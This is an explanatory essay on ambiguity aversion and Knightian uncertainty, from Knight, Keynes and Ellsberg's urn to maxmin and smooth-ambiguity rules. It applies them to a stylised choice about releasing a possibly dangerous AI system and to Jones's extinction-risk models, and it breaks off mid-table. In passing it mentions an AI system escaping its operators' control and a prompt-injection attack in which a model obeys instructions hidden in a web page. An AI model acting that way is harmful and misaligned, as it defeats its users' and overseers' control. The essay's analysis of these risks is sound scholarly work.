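# Ambiguity Aversion and Knightian Uncertainty in Decisions about Transformative Technology

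## Risk, unknown probabilities and the choice about advanced AI

Decision theory is the study of how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are unsure what will happen. Its standard method requires a value and a probability for every possible outcome. The chooser multiplies the two, adds up the products for each option and takes the option with the highest total. This is easy for a lottery or a fire insurance policy, because anyone can work out the probabilities or look them up, but much harder when nobody can say where the probabilities should come from.

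Many people think that decisions about advanced AI involve unknown probabilities. A company about to release the most capable system yet may accept that the system could do enormous good and could also cause a catastrophe, but have no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate the probability of one. Decision theorists call unknown or partly known probabilities *ambiguity*. They have argued for about a century over how a sensible person should deal with it, mostly using examples from business and urns of coloured balls. Some would act on a best estimate, others would lean towards caution, and others doubt that anyone can always rank the options.

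### Knight and Keynes

The argument usually starts with the American economist Frank Knight, who in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) reserved "risk" for cases in which people know how often each outcome occurs in a group of similar instances. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which they do not know this, generally because the situation is too unlike any other to belong to a group.

Knight wanted to explain why businesses make profits. A nearly constant share of a champagne maker's bottles burst, so the maker can treat the loss as a fixed cost, like wages, and include it in the price. Fire is unpredictable for the owner of one building but quite predictable for an insurer of thousands. Knight argued that competition can absorb hazards like these but not uncertainty that nobody can measure, and that profit goes to the people who bear that uncertainty.

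Knight traces probabilities to three sources in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*. Some come from calculation, as with a perfect die, and some from statistics, as with fires. The rest are "estimates", for which there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. He draws no sharp line between statistics and estimates, because hardly any case is absolutely unique and hardly any group is perfectly uniform.

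*Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013), a survey of the field, interprets Knight as saying that a businessman facing uncertainty still forms probabilities but has no objective basis for them. This interpretation follows an earlier paper by the economists LeRoy and Singell, and contradicts the common reading that people facing Knightian uncertainty have no probabilities in mind. Knight even wrote that, for a single decision taken by itself, there is "no difference for conduct" between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty.

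Knight illustrated this with an urn. One man knows only that it holds red and black balls, while another knows that there are three red balls to every black one. Knight says that if the first man has to bet, he must act as though the chances were even. But in the same chapter he also says that action depends as much on a person's confidence in an opinion as on the opinion itself. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if the first man must bet exactly as he would on an urn he knew to be half red, it is hard to see how his lack of confidence could affect his bet.

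The British economist John Maynard Keynes went further than Knight in a book of the same year, *A Treatise on Probability*. For Keynes, a probability is a logical relation between evidence and a proposition: the degree of belief that the evidence makes rational. Such a relation need not have a number. Gerrard (2022), in *The Road Less Travelled*, lists the four kinds of probability that Keynes allowed: numerical probabilities, non-numerical probabilities that people can rank, non-numerical probabilities that they cannot rank against each other, and unknown probabilities. Keynes thought, for example, that when we set out for a walk, rain is sometimes neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor exactly as likely. Machina and Siniscalchi call this theory the earliest formal statement of beliefs that numerical probabilities may be unable to represent.

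Keynes also distinguished a probability from its *weight*, the amount of relevant evidence behind it. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has just picked it up may both put the probability of heads at one half, but the first person's judgement has far more weight. Knight also cared about confidence, but he measured it by a further probability, the chance that the estimate is right. Gerrard regards this difference over confidence as the main reason the two theories cannot be merged.

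The best-known sentence in this literature is Keynes's "We simply do not know". It comes from *The General Theory of Employment* (Keynes, 1937), a February 1937 article that answered critics of a book he had published the year before. Some later papers date the sentence to 1921, perhaps because they confuse the article with the *Treatise*. Keynes's examples of uncertainty were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and the obsolescence of a new invention. For these he saw "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". He did not consider roulette uncertain in this sense, and he considered the weather only moderately so.

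People still have to act, so they fall back on conventions. They assume that the future will resemble the present, trust that current prices and opinions reflect future prospects correctly, and copy the majority. Keynes thought little of these conventions because their basis is so weak that a change of mood can overturn them without warning.

### Bounded uncertainty, pure uncertainty and unawareness

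*Knightian uncertainty* has since become the usual name for a situation in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't give them well-founded probabilities. It comes in degrees. Under *bounded uncertainty*, people know that a probability lies within some range, but nothing more about it. For example, a developer's advisers might all agree that the chance of a new AI system escaping its operators' control is between 1% and 20%, while none of them can defend a narrower range. If the range shrank to between 4% and 5%, the developer would face something close to ordinary risk.

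If the range of probabilities widened to cover nearly everything from 0 to 100%, the developer would face *pure* Knightian uncertainty. An example might be whether voters will still be able to dismiss their governments fifty years after AI systems have taken over most of the work of the state. The list of outcomes is complete, since the answer is either yes or no, but it is quite unclear why 30% would be a better estimate than 70%.

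An old proposal for such cases is the principle of insufficient reason, which treats possibilities as equally probable when there is no reason to favour one over another. Keynes raised several objections, which Machina and Siniscalchi go through. One is that the result can depend on which quantity the principle is applied to. For example, a one-pound weight might have a volume somewhere between 1 and 3 cubic inches. If every volume is equally probable, there is an even chance that the volume exceeds 2 cubic inches, and so that the density is below half a pound per cubic inch. But the density must be between one third and 1 pound per cubic inch, and if every density is equally probable, there is an even chance that it is below two thirds.

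The same problem affects the developer's range of 1% to 20%. If an adviser spreads probability evenly over the percentages, the chance of losing control is as likely to be above 10.5% as below it. If the adviser instead writes the chance as "one in *N*" and spreads probability evenly over *N* from 5 to 100, the median falls to 1.9%. The adviser has the same information in both cases, but the medians differ by a factor of more than five because the chance is written differently.

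*Unawareness* is a deeper kind of ignorance, in which people cannot even list everything that might happen. A regulator listing AI harms in the 1990s could hardly have included an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page and a language model follows them as if they came from its user. Knight allowed for this too, describing occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that one could hardly call them errors of judgement.

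The economist George Shackle built a theory around the problem in the 1940s. Probabilities have to add up to one, so giving some probability to a newly imagined possibility means lowering the probability of others. Shackle proposed measuring instead how surprised a person would be by each outcome, so that a new hypothesis need not make the old ones less credible. If four equally good candidates apply for a post, each has a probability of one quarter, and nobody would be surprised to see any of them appointed. If four more equally good candidates apply, each probability falls to one eighth, but it would still be no surprise to see any of them appointed.

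Some writers think that Knight's uncertainty was largely of this sort. Gerrard reports a classification by Packard, Clark and Klein, three theorists of entrepreneurship, based on whether the lists of options and outcomes are closed or open. They put ambiguity with closed lists and Knight's uncertainty with open ones. The formal theory that follows mostly needs a closed list, which limits its use for decisions about AI if the worst outcome is one nobody has yet described.

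### Expected utility and Savage's axioms

The standard method has a precise form. *Utility* is a number for how good an outcome is in the eyes of the person choosing. If an option leads to outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its *expected utility* is

p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Daniel Bernoulli proposed the idea in the eighteenth century, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put it on a formal footing in 1944. Their version takes the probabilities as given, as in a casino.

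When probabilities are not given, one can try to infer the probabilities a person assigns from their choices. The philosopher Frank Ramsey showed how in 1926. Suppose someone is indifferent between a certain outcome with a utility of 40 and a bet with a utility of 100 if it rains and 0 if it does not. If they choose by expected utility, they assign rain a probability of 0.4. Ramsey had to assume that people choose this way. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage removed that assumption by deriving utilities and probabilities together from axioms about preferences alone.

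Machina and Siniscalchi set out six axioms for options with finitely many outcomes. Roughly, they come to this:

- The person can rank any two options, and the rankings do not run in circles.
- If two options have the same result in some event, that shared result makes no difference to the choice between them. This is the *sure-thing principle*.
- Swapping a prize for a better one, in any event that matters, improves an option.
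- The event on which the person would rather stake a prize does not depend on what the prize is.
- The person is not indifferent between all outcomes.
- The person can always divide the possibilities so finely that changing the result in any one small piece does not reverse a strict preference.

The argument that follows relies mainly on the sure-thing principle. Suppose a laboratory is choosing between two safety plans for a model, and the plans cost the same and have the same effects if the model never leaves the building. Under the principle, the laboratory should compare the plans only on what happens if the model does leave, because what happens otherwise, good or bad, is the same under both.

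Savage proved that anyone whose preferences obey the axioms chooses *as if* they assigned a definite probability to every event and maximised expected utility. They need not be aware of these probabilities or have good evidence for them. Two people may obey every axiom and disagree completely about the chance of an AI catastrophe. But both must treat a 10% chance based on little evidence the same as a 10% chance on a roulette wheel. If the axioms are right, Knight's distinction may describe a real difference in evidence, but it should not affect a person's choices.

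### Ellsberg's urn

Some economists had already reached a similar view. In 1951, Kenneth Arrow wrote that Knight's uncertainties seemed to have "surprisingly many" of the properties of ordinary probabilities. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the American research institute RAND, quotes this remark at the start of *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). He was looking for a choice that would show the difference between Knight's uncertainties and ordinary probabilities.

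An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion, so there may be anywhere from 0 to 60 black balls. Someone draws one ball at random. The player first chooses between bets A and B, then between bets C and D. The table gives the prizes in dollars.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
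| A | 100 | 0 | 0 | exactly 1/3 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | 0 | 100 | 100 | exactly 2/3 |

Later experiments have broadly confirmed that most people choose A over B and D over C. Each choice seems natural on its own, because players are choosing the bet whose chances they know.

No probabilities are consistent with preferring both A to B and D to C. Let r, b and y be the player's probabilities of red, black and yellow. A player who maximizes expected utility and would rather have 100 dollars than nothing prefers A to B only if r is greater than b. That player prefers D to C only if b + y is greater than r + y, which means b must be greater than r.

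A suspicious player might guess that the urn holds only 20 black balls and 40 yellow ones. That player should choose A over B, because A wins on 30 balls and B on 20, but should then choose C over D, because C wins on 70 and D on 60. With 40 black balls, the right choices are B and D, and with exactly 30, the two bets in each pair are equally good. Suspicion about the urn can therefore explain choosing A or choosing D, but not both, unless the player suspects that the urn is short of black balls when choosing between A and B and short of yellow ones when choosing between C and D.

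The choices also break the sure-thing principle directly. A and B both pay nothing on yellow, and changing that payment to 100 dollars turns A into C and B into D. Because the change is the same for both bets, anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D. But the change matters a great deal to a player with the usual preferences, because it makes the chance of winning known for D and unknown for C.

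Ellsberg described this behaviour as deliberate and orderly. He thought that many people who choose this way act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates indicate, without expecting the worst. Whether this is reasonable is still disputed. The term "ambiguity" comes from the same article, where it means a quality of a person's information that depends on its amount, reliability and unanimity. Unanimity matters for AI because specialists disagree widely.

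*Ambiguity aversion* is a preference for a bet with known probabilities over a similar bet with unknown ones. It differs from *risk aversion*, which is a dislike of spread when the probabilities are known, and a person can have either without the other. Someone who would rather have 45 dollars for certain than an even chance of 100 is risk averse, and expected utility can explain that choice. If the utility of money is its square root, for example, the even chance has an expected utility of 5, the same as 25 dollars for certain, so the person takes the 45 dollars. The shape of the utility function cannot explain the urn choices, because all four bets pay either 100 dollars or nothing, and the contradiction between r and b appears for every utility function that ranks 100 dollars above nothing.

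The ambiguity-averse player does not hold a single probability for every event. This is more central to ambiguity aversion than violating the sure-thing principle. Machina and Siniscalchi point out that people can violate that principle and still hold single probabilities, as in some well-known puzzles about lotteries with stated odds.

### Three options for deploying an AI system

The same structure appears in a simple choice about AI. A developer has finished a powerful system that is either safe or dangerous, but nobody yet knows which. The developer can release it everywhere at once (Proceed), release it step by step with checks (Staged), or hold it back (Delay). The payoffs are utilities.

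| Option | If the AI is safe | If the AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | −1000 |
| Staged | 70 | −300 |
| Delay | 20 | 0 |

A staged release gives up part of the benefit of a safe system and limits the harm from a dangerous one. Delay avoids the harm and loses most of the benefit. The numbers are illustrative values that keep the arithmetic simple, not estimates for any real system.

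Let p be the probability that the system is dangerous. The developer knows only that p lies between 1% and 20%, so this is a case of bounded uncertainty. The expected utility of Proceed is 100 × (1 − p) − 1000 × p, or 100 − 1100p. The formulas below for the other two options are derived the same way.

| Option | Expected utility | At p = 1% | At p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 − 1100p | 89 | −120 |
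| Staged | 70 − 370p | 66.3 | −4 |
| Delay | 20 − 20p | 19.8 | 16 |

The order from best to worst is Proceed, Staged, Delay at 1% and the reverse at 20%. Proceed changes by 209 points across that range and Delay by less than 4, so not knowing the probability matters far more to the developer when evaluating Proceed than when evaluating Delay.

The example is simpler than a real decision. It lists every outcome, which leaves out unawareness, and it assumes that the developer's choice doesn't affect whether the system is dangerous. Because the payoffs are utilities, they already include any risk aversion the developer has. If the developer knew that p was 10%, the expected utilities would be −10 for Proceed, 33 for Staged and 18 for Delay, so Staged would be the best choice. But the evidence also allows other values, and the developer has no reason to prefer 10% to 2% or 19%.

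## Acting on a single best-estimate probability

Each of the three options is best at some probability within the developer's range of 1% to 20%. The simplest response is to estimate a single probability from the available evidence and choose as though it were the true one. Defenders of this response think unknown probabilities need no special rule.

The economist Milton Friedman held a strong form of this view, writing in 1976 that he did not think Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty was valid, and that economists could treat people as if they had a numerical probability for everything that might happen. Friedman said he was following Savage, but Zappia explains in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities* that Savage's claim was also about how people *should* choose. Ellsberg's urn is strong evidence against Friedman's version, because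 most people's choices there fit no assignment of probabilities. It is weaker evidence against Savage's, because people who choose that way may be making a mistake.

People who side with Savage usually call themselves *Bayesians*. A Bayesian expresses every degree of belief as a probability and revises it as evidence comes in.

### Every choice implies odds

The developer has to do something while waiting for a well-founded probability, and in this example waiting is one of the three options. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, stressed this point in a series of posts in 2014, which grew out of an argument with a friend who refused to put a probability on the idea that we live in a computer simulation. Soares replied that "eventually I have to act", and that acting means picking the most accurate probability he can, however uncomfortable he is with it. In a comment on his third post, he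 describes Bayesians as treating every choice as a bet about which available action is best. Nobody can refuse all such bets, because doing nothing is also a choice.

If the developer maximises expected utility, their choice therefore implies a range for p. Proceed and Staged are equally good when 100 − 1100p = 70 − 370p, which gives p = 30/730, or about 4.1%. Staged and Delay are equally good when 70 − 370p = 20 − 20p, which gives p = 50/350, or about 14.3%. Proceed is best below 4.1%, Staged between the two values and Delay above 14.3%. A developer who releases the system everywhere at once is acting as if the chance of danger were below 4.1%, even if they believe that nobody can know that chance.

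Many people feel that such a calculation is reckless when the stakes are high. Soares's final post, *Knightian uncertainty* (2014), answers that caution belongs in the utilities. He compares a sure $100 with a gamble on a thousand-sided die, which costs him $898 if he rolls a 1 and pays $101 otherwise. The gamble is worth slightly more on average, but he would take the sure $100, because losing $898 hurts more than the extra dollar helps. If the numbers were utilities instead of dollars, he would take the gamble, because they would already include how much the loss hurts. Similarly, a developer who thinks p is 10.5% but feels that Staged is too dangerous should look again at the −300. If the true figure is worse than about −426, the same decision rule favors Delay.

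Soares also argues that special rules don't make decisions as cautious as they are meant to. His friend judged each option by its lowest expected utility across the range of probabilities. Soares imagines a player who has one of two boxes but does not know which. Each box has a drawer A and a drawer B. Drawer A gives a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of winning a little over $99,000, for an average gain of $3 in the first box and $5 in the second. Drawer B gives a sure $2 in the first box and a sure $10 in the second. Both drawers have their lowest average in the first box, $3 for A and $2 for B, so anyone using the friend's rule opens drawer A and almost always loses $1,000.

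This does show that the friend's rule protects only against unknown probabilities, and that someone following it gambles as freely as any Bayesian when the probabilities are known. But the example measures outcomes in dollars rather than utility. If the player dislikes losing $1,000 enough to prefer a sure $2, and includes that dislike in the utilities as Soares recommends, the friend's rule selects drawer B as well.

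Soares concedes that thinking about the worst case may be a good habit for people, even if an ideal reasoner would not need it, because people are overconfident and rarely know their own utilities.

### Why only the average matters

A Bayesian may be quite unsure what p is. Bayesians usually handle this by putting probabilities, often called *second-order* probabilities, on the possible values of p and averaging over them.

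Suppose one urn has 1 black ball in 100 and another has 20 in 100. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn and then draws a ball. The chance of a black ball is half of 1% plus half of 20%, or 10.5%. A bet on a single draw is therefore equivalent to a bet on an urn in which exactly 10.5% of the balls are black.

The developer's problem has the same form. Each option's expected utility is a straight line in p, a − bp, and the average of a straight line depends only on the average of p:

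E[a − bp] = a − b × E[p].

With equal weight on 1% and 20%, the mean is 10.5%. Proceed is then worth −15.5, Staged about 31.2 and Delay 17.9, so Staged has the highest value. A developer whose advisers all agreed on 10.5% would get the same three numbers, so the width of the range doesn't affect the decision.

Uncertainty about a probability sometimes affects the expected result. Suppose the developer plans ten releases, each with the same unknown chance p of disaster, and the releases are otherwise independent. If p is 10.5%, all ten go well about 33% of the time. If p is equally likely to be 1% or 20%, its average is still 10.5%, but all ten go well about 51% of the time, because they will very probably all go well if p is 1%. The Bayesian still needs no special rule here, but has to work out the result for each value of p before averaging.

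Uncertainty about p also matters when the developer can learn more before choosing. If a test could show whether p is 1% or 20%, the developer would choose Proceed in the first case, with an expected value of 89, and Delay in the second, with an expected value of 16. The average is 52.5, compared with 31.2 for choosing Staged without the test, so the test is worth up to about 21 points. A test that could only distinguish 6% from 13% would be worth nothing, because Staged is best at both. On this view, better estimates are valuable when they might change the developer's choice. Small errors near a switching point matter little. At p = 4%, for example, choosing Staged instead of Proceed loses less than one point.

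### Growth against the risk of extinction

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, applies this method to AI as a whole. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he asks when AI progress should continue despite a risk of human extinction. The working-paper version (2023) has two models.

In the simpler one, society decides how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. Each year raises consumption by a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Society picks the T that maximises

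e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

the chance of surviving multiplied by the utility of the consumption that survivors enjoy. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as δ times the value of a year of life is less than g, where that value is measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the value today is roughly 6.

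Jones sets g at 10%, far above the usual 2%. If δ is 1%, society should continue until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, this takes 40 years, over which consumption grows 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. If δ is 2%, society should stop at once, because 2% times 6 is 12%, which is already more than g. Jones made up both values of δ for illustration, but he thinks the range of reasonable uncertainty surely includes them.

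Raising the annual extinction risk from 1% to 2% therefore cuts the optimal period of AI use from 40 years to none. A Bayesian who gave the two risks equal weight would put the average chance of survival into Jones's formula and choose about seven and a half years, not the midpoint of 20. In those seven and a half years, consumption would roughly double, and the risk of extinction would be about 11%.

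Risk aversion matters just as much. Jones measures it with a coefficient that equals 1 for logarithmic utility and is higher when the value of extra consumption falls faster. With δ at 1%, raising the coefficient from 1 to 2 cuts the 40 years to 4.5 and the total risk to 4%. Raising it to 3 cuts them to 2.4 years and 2%.

In the second model the extinction risk comes only once, when society adopts the AI. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking.

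| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a coefficient of 2 or 3, utility has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption adds little to an already comfortable life. Longer lives are different because a lower risk of dying from cancer can offset a higher risk of dying from AI, and only the total risk of death matters. In slides from November, Jones (2025) gives a rounder and stricter figure of 2% or less for both coefficients when AI brings only growth.

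The table also shows when an unknown probability affects the decision. Suppose the chance of extinction is between 1% and 20%. With a coefficient of 2, if growth is AI's only benefit, the cutoff of 4.9% falls within that range, so the decision depends on the best estimate. If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises to 29%, above the whole range, and a planner who accepts the rest of the model should adopt the AI without settling on an estimate.

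The model makes other strong assumptions. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and he notes that many people would disagree and might want lower cutoffs. He also leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. Tom Houlden's extension of the model, written for effective altruists, adds a pause. Houlden corrected an error in the code in August 2025, and in the corrected version some pause is best for certain parameter values.

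### How much to spend on safety

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the value US agencies place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up about 4% of GDP.

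His baseline is a 1% risk of extinction that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that half. Risk aversion is fixed at 2, and future generations count for nothing. Under these assumptions society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which brings the risk down to 0.67%. The answer changes a good deal with the assumed risk:

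| Risk without spending | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |

At 0.1%, even the first dollar of safety spending costs more than it saves. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the baseline answer to 29.5%.

Jones handles uncertainty by drawing the main parameters at random 10 million times, with the risk anywhere from 0 to 2%, and finding the best share of GDP for each draw. The best share averages 8.1% and is zero in 33% of the draws. These results show how much the answer depends on the inputs, but 8.1% is an average of recommendations, and a Bayesian should average beliefs instead. The two methods can give widely different answers. If the risk is equally likely to be 0 or 2% and everything else is at the baseline, the two recommendations are 0 and 23.2%, which average 11.6%. But expected utility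 in this model is linear in the risk, so a Bayesian should use the mean risk of 1%, for which the best share is 15.8%.

In the published chapter (2025), Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considered. This minimum is easier to defend than any exact share. He told Dave Gilson of Stanford's business school (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number is.

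### Elster's objection

The philosopher Jon Elster made the main objection to this approach in 1983. He argued that people can always be made to state a probability, but that acting on it is not necessarily rational. For example, a political scientist could be persuaded to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but it would be odd to base any decision on it.

In the developer's problem, such a number can change which option is best. Spreading probability evenly over the percentages gives a mean of 10.5%, at which Staged is best, but spreading it evenly over the "one in *N*" version of the same range gives a mean of about 3.2%, at which Proceed is best. A Bayesian would say that the developer should choose between these starting points by thinking about AI systems rather than by applying a formula. This is sensible advice, but Elster objects that in some cases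 people know too little to follow it.

Bayesians usually reply that refusing to give a number still implies one, because the developer has to pick an option and that choice reveals the odds. But choosing Staged reveals only that p is between 4.1% and 14.3%, and only if the developer maximises expected utility, which is the point in dispute. A developer who picks Delay to avoid the worst outcome may have no view about p. The reply does show that the developer must still choose without an estimate of p, so critics of the Bayesian view need to explain how. Whether choices that fit no probability are irrational is a separate question, which depends largely on how well such choices hold up over time.

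### How the two camps misread each other

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023) that some of the disagreement over AI may come from people meaning different things by a stated probability. Under what he calls *inside view norms*, people report what their own picture of the world implies, without adjusting for flaws they can't identify. Under *Knightian norms*, they adjust for such flaws first, so someone who can't imagine any plausible future in which humans and aliens cooperate might still put the chance at 10% or 30%, because people's imaginations often fail on this subject.

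Ngo describes a conversation in which one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 90%. The other assumes this figure already allows for unknown flaws in the speaker's model, thinks any honest allowance would exceed 10%, and concludes that the speaker is claiming an impossible ability to predict the future. They argue about whether anyone can forecast that well and never get to the reasons for expecting a catastrophe. Ngo says this kept happening in his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI. He recommends describing the model behind the estimate instead, for example by saying that one sees very few plausible paths to survival. A listener can then convert that into a probability of 10%, 50% or 90% and still discuss the paths.

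Ngo favours Knightian norms, but he treats the adjustment as something people can estimate from how long they have studied a subject and how well their past predictions turned out. That puts him closer to the Bayesians than the word "Knightian" suggests. Several readers of the post doubted that the problem was mainly one of communication. One pointed out that distrusting a model lowers the estimated chance of catastrophe only if whatever replaces the model gives a lower estimate.

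Ngo also thinks that the size of the adjustment often makes little difference to what people should do. But it can matter a lot when the switching points are as close together as the developer's. Suppose an adviser's model implies a 20% chance that the system is dangerous, but the adviser thinks the model is only 50% likely to be right and would otherwise say 2%. The adjusted probability is 11%, which makes Staged the best option. If the adviser reports 20% and the developer assumes that figure is already adjusted, the developer will choose Delay.

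## Decision rules that penalise unknown probabilities

In a one-off choice, a Bayesian developer uses only the average of the possible probabilities. Critics think an option should be rated lower when its value depends heavily on a probability nobody knows. Since the 1980s, economists have developed several rules that do this. The rules differ in how much they lower an option's rating and in how much the developer has to know to apply them.

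### Maxmin expected utility

The best-known rule does without a single probability. The chooser starts from a *set of priors*, which contains every probability assignment they treat as admissible before further evidence, and works out each option's expected utility under all of them. Each option then counts for its lowest result:

V(f) = min over p in C of E_p[u(f)].

*Maxmin expected utility* means choosing the option f with the highest V(f) = min_{p∈C} E_p[u(f)], where C is the set of priors, u is the utility function and E_p is the expected value if p is the true probability. The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler supplied the axioms for it in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989).

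The developer's set contains every probability from 1% to 20%. All three options have their lowest expected utility at 20%, with −120 for Proceed, −4 for Staged and 16 for Delay, so the developer chooses Delay. The rule still uses probabilities, whereas plain maximin compares only the worst outcomes of −1000, −300 and 0. If the range ended at 10%, the lowest expected utilities would be −10, 33 and 18, so the developer would choose Staged, but under maximin they would still choose Delay.

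Maxmin expected utility also explains the usual choices from Ellsberg's urn. If winning has a utility of 1 and losing 0, the rule values each bet at its lowest possible chance of winning, which is 1/3 for A (red), 0 for B (black), 1/3 for C (red or yellow) and 2/3 for D (black or yellow). The chance of winning B is lowest when the urn holds no black balls, and the chance of winning C is lowest when all 60 unknown balls are black. The player therefore prefers A to B and D to C.

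The contradiction disappears because the player uses a different prior for each bet. With the full range of priors, the player is so pessimistic that they value C no more than A, although C also pays on yellow. But Machina and Siniscalchi note that a narrower range also produces the usual choices, as long as it includes probabilities of black both below and above one third.

Gilboa and Schmeidler had to relax an axiom called *independence*, which implies the sure-thing principle. Suppose someone prefers f to g, and a fair coin will decide whether they get their choice between those two or a third option h. Independence requires them to still choose f over g, whatever h is. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when h has the same value in every state of the world. They add an axiom of *uncertainty aversion*, under which a person who is indifferent between two options likes a coin toss between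 them at least as much as either one.

Hedging motivates the second axiom. A bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth 0 to the pessimistic player. If a coin decides which bet the player holds, the chance of winning is exactly one third, however the 60 balls divide. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone who obeys these axioms and a few standard ones chooses as if applying the formula, and that the person's choices determine the set of priors (strictly, its closed and convex form).

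Every option in the developer's problem does worse if the system is dangerous, so none can serve as a hedge, and a maxmin developer acts exactly like a Bayesian who is sure that p is 20%. The two differ when an option does better in a disaster. Suppose the developer can also buy emergency defences, which lose 5 points if the system is safe and gain 60 if it is dangerous. Their expected value is −5 + 65p, which runs from −4.35 at 1% to 8 at 20%. Having refused a staged release as if danger were quite likely, the developer would also refuse the defences as a separate purchase, as if danger were very unlikely. But adding the defences to a staged release raises its lowest expected utility from −4 to 4, because they help when the release goes badly. A developer using this rule therefore has to consider such purchases together.

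Some AI researchers have built the rule into software agents. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes agents that learn from rewards. They average over several models when the designer can give those models meaningful weights. Otherwise, they choose the policy with the highest expected reward under the least favourable model.

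### Weighing the worst case against the best

Always judging an option by its lowest expected utility looks extreme, since the evidence allows the best case too. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in the early 1950s, and its modern version is *α-maxmin*:

V(f) = α × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility).

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the worst case. At α = 1 the formula gives maxmin expected utility, and at 0 the chooser looks only at the best case. For the developer, the three options are worth:

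- Proceed: 89 − 209α
- Staged: 66.3 − 70.3α
- Delay: 19.8 − 3.8α

Proceed is best if α is below about 0.16, Staged from there to about 0.70, and Delay above that. All three options do best when the probability is 1% and worst when it is 20%, so putting weight α on the worst case is the same as acting on a single probability of 1% + 19% × α. Weights of 0.16 and 0.70 therefore correspond to the earlier switching points of 4.1% and 14.3%.

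An observer who sees only a developer's choices often can't separate the range, which is meant to describe the evidence, from α, which is meant to describe the developer's caution. In an example Machina and Siniscalchi give from Ellsberg's urn, one player thinks there may be anywhere from 0 to 60 black balls and puts a weight of two thirds on the worst case. Another looks only at the worst case but thinks there are between 20 and 40. Both value a bet on black at 2/9, and they make the same choices in every case. Similarly, a developer who picks Staged may be fairly relaxed about a wide range or very cautious about a narrow one.

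Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2004), in *Differentiating ambiguity and ambiguity attitude*, tried to infer the range of probabilities from a person's behaviour. They represented the preferences that ambiguity does not affect by a set of probabilities, and treated the rest of the behaviour as the person's attitude to that set. They also gave axioms for α-maxmin. Machina and Siniscalchi report a later finding that those axioms can hold only when α is 0 or 1, which excludes the intermediate values that make the rule attractive. Other economists have since found axioms that allow intermediate values, but these apply to experiments that people can repeat indefinitely.

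Schmeidler's *Choquet expected utility*, also from 1989, replaces the set of priors with weights that need not add up as probabilities do. A player might give black and yellow a weight of 1/6 each, but give "black or yellow" 2/3. The extra third reflects how little the player knows about the split between black and yellow. If red has a weight of 1/3 and "red or yellow" has 1/2, bets A to D are worth 1/3, 1/6, 1/2 and 2/3, which again gives the usual choices. The model keeps independence for options that do well and badly in the same circumstances, because mixing them provides no hedge. Proceed, Staged and Delay are all of this kind, so here too the developer would act on a single probability.

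### Smooth ambiguity

The rules so far use only the ends of the developer's range. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that uses everything in between as well:

V(f) = the average, with weights μ, of φ(E_p[u(f)]).

The weights μ are the chooser's second-order probabilities for the values of p. The function φ transforms each expected utility before the averaging. If φ is a straight line, the chooser is an ordinary Bayesian. If it bends downwards, a fall in expected utility lowers the average by more than an equal rise increases it, so the chooser dislikes options whose expected utility varies a lot with p. Economists model risk aversion in the same way, but they apply the curved function to money instead of expected utilities.

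A common choice is φ(x) = −exp(−ax), where a larger a means more aversion to ambiguity. Suppose the developer gives 1% and 20% equal weight and sets a at 0.02. Staged is worth 66.3 or −4, which φ turns into about −0.266 and −1.083. Their average is −0.674, which is also the value of φ for a sure utility of 19.7. This sure utility is the option's *certainty equivalent*, which the table shows for all three options.

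| Aversion to ambiguity | Proceed | Staged | Delay | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a = 0) | −15.5 | 31.2 | 17.9 | Staged |
| a = 0.02 | −86 | 19.7 | 17.9 | Staged |
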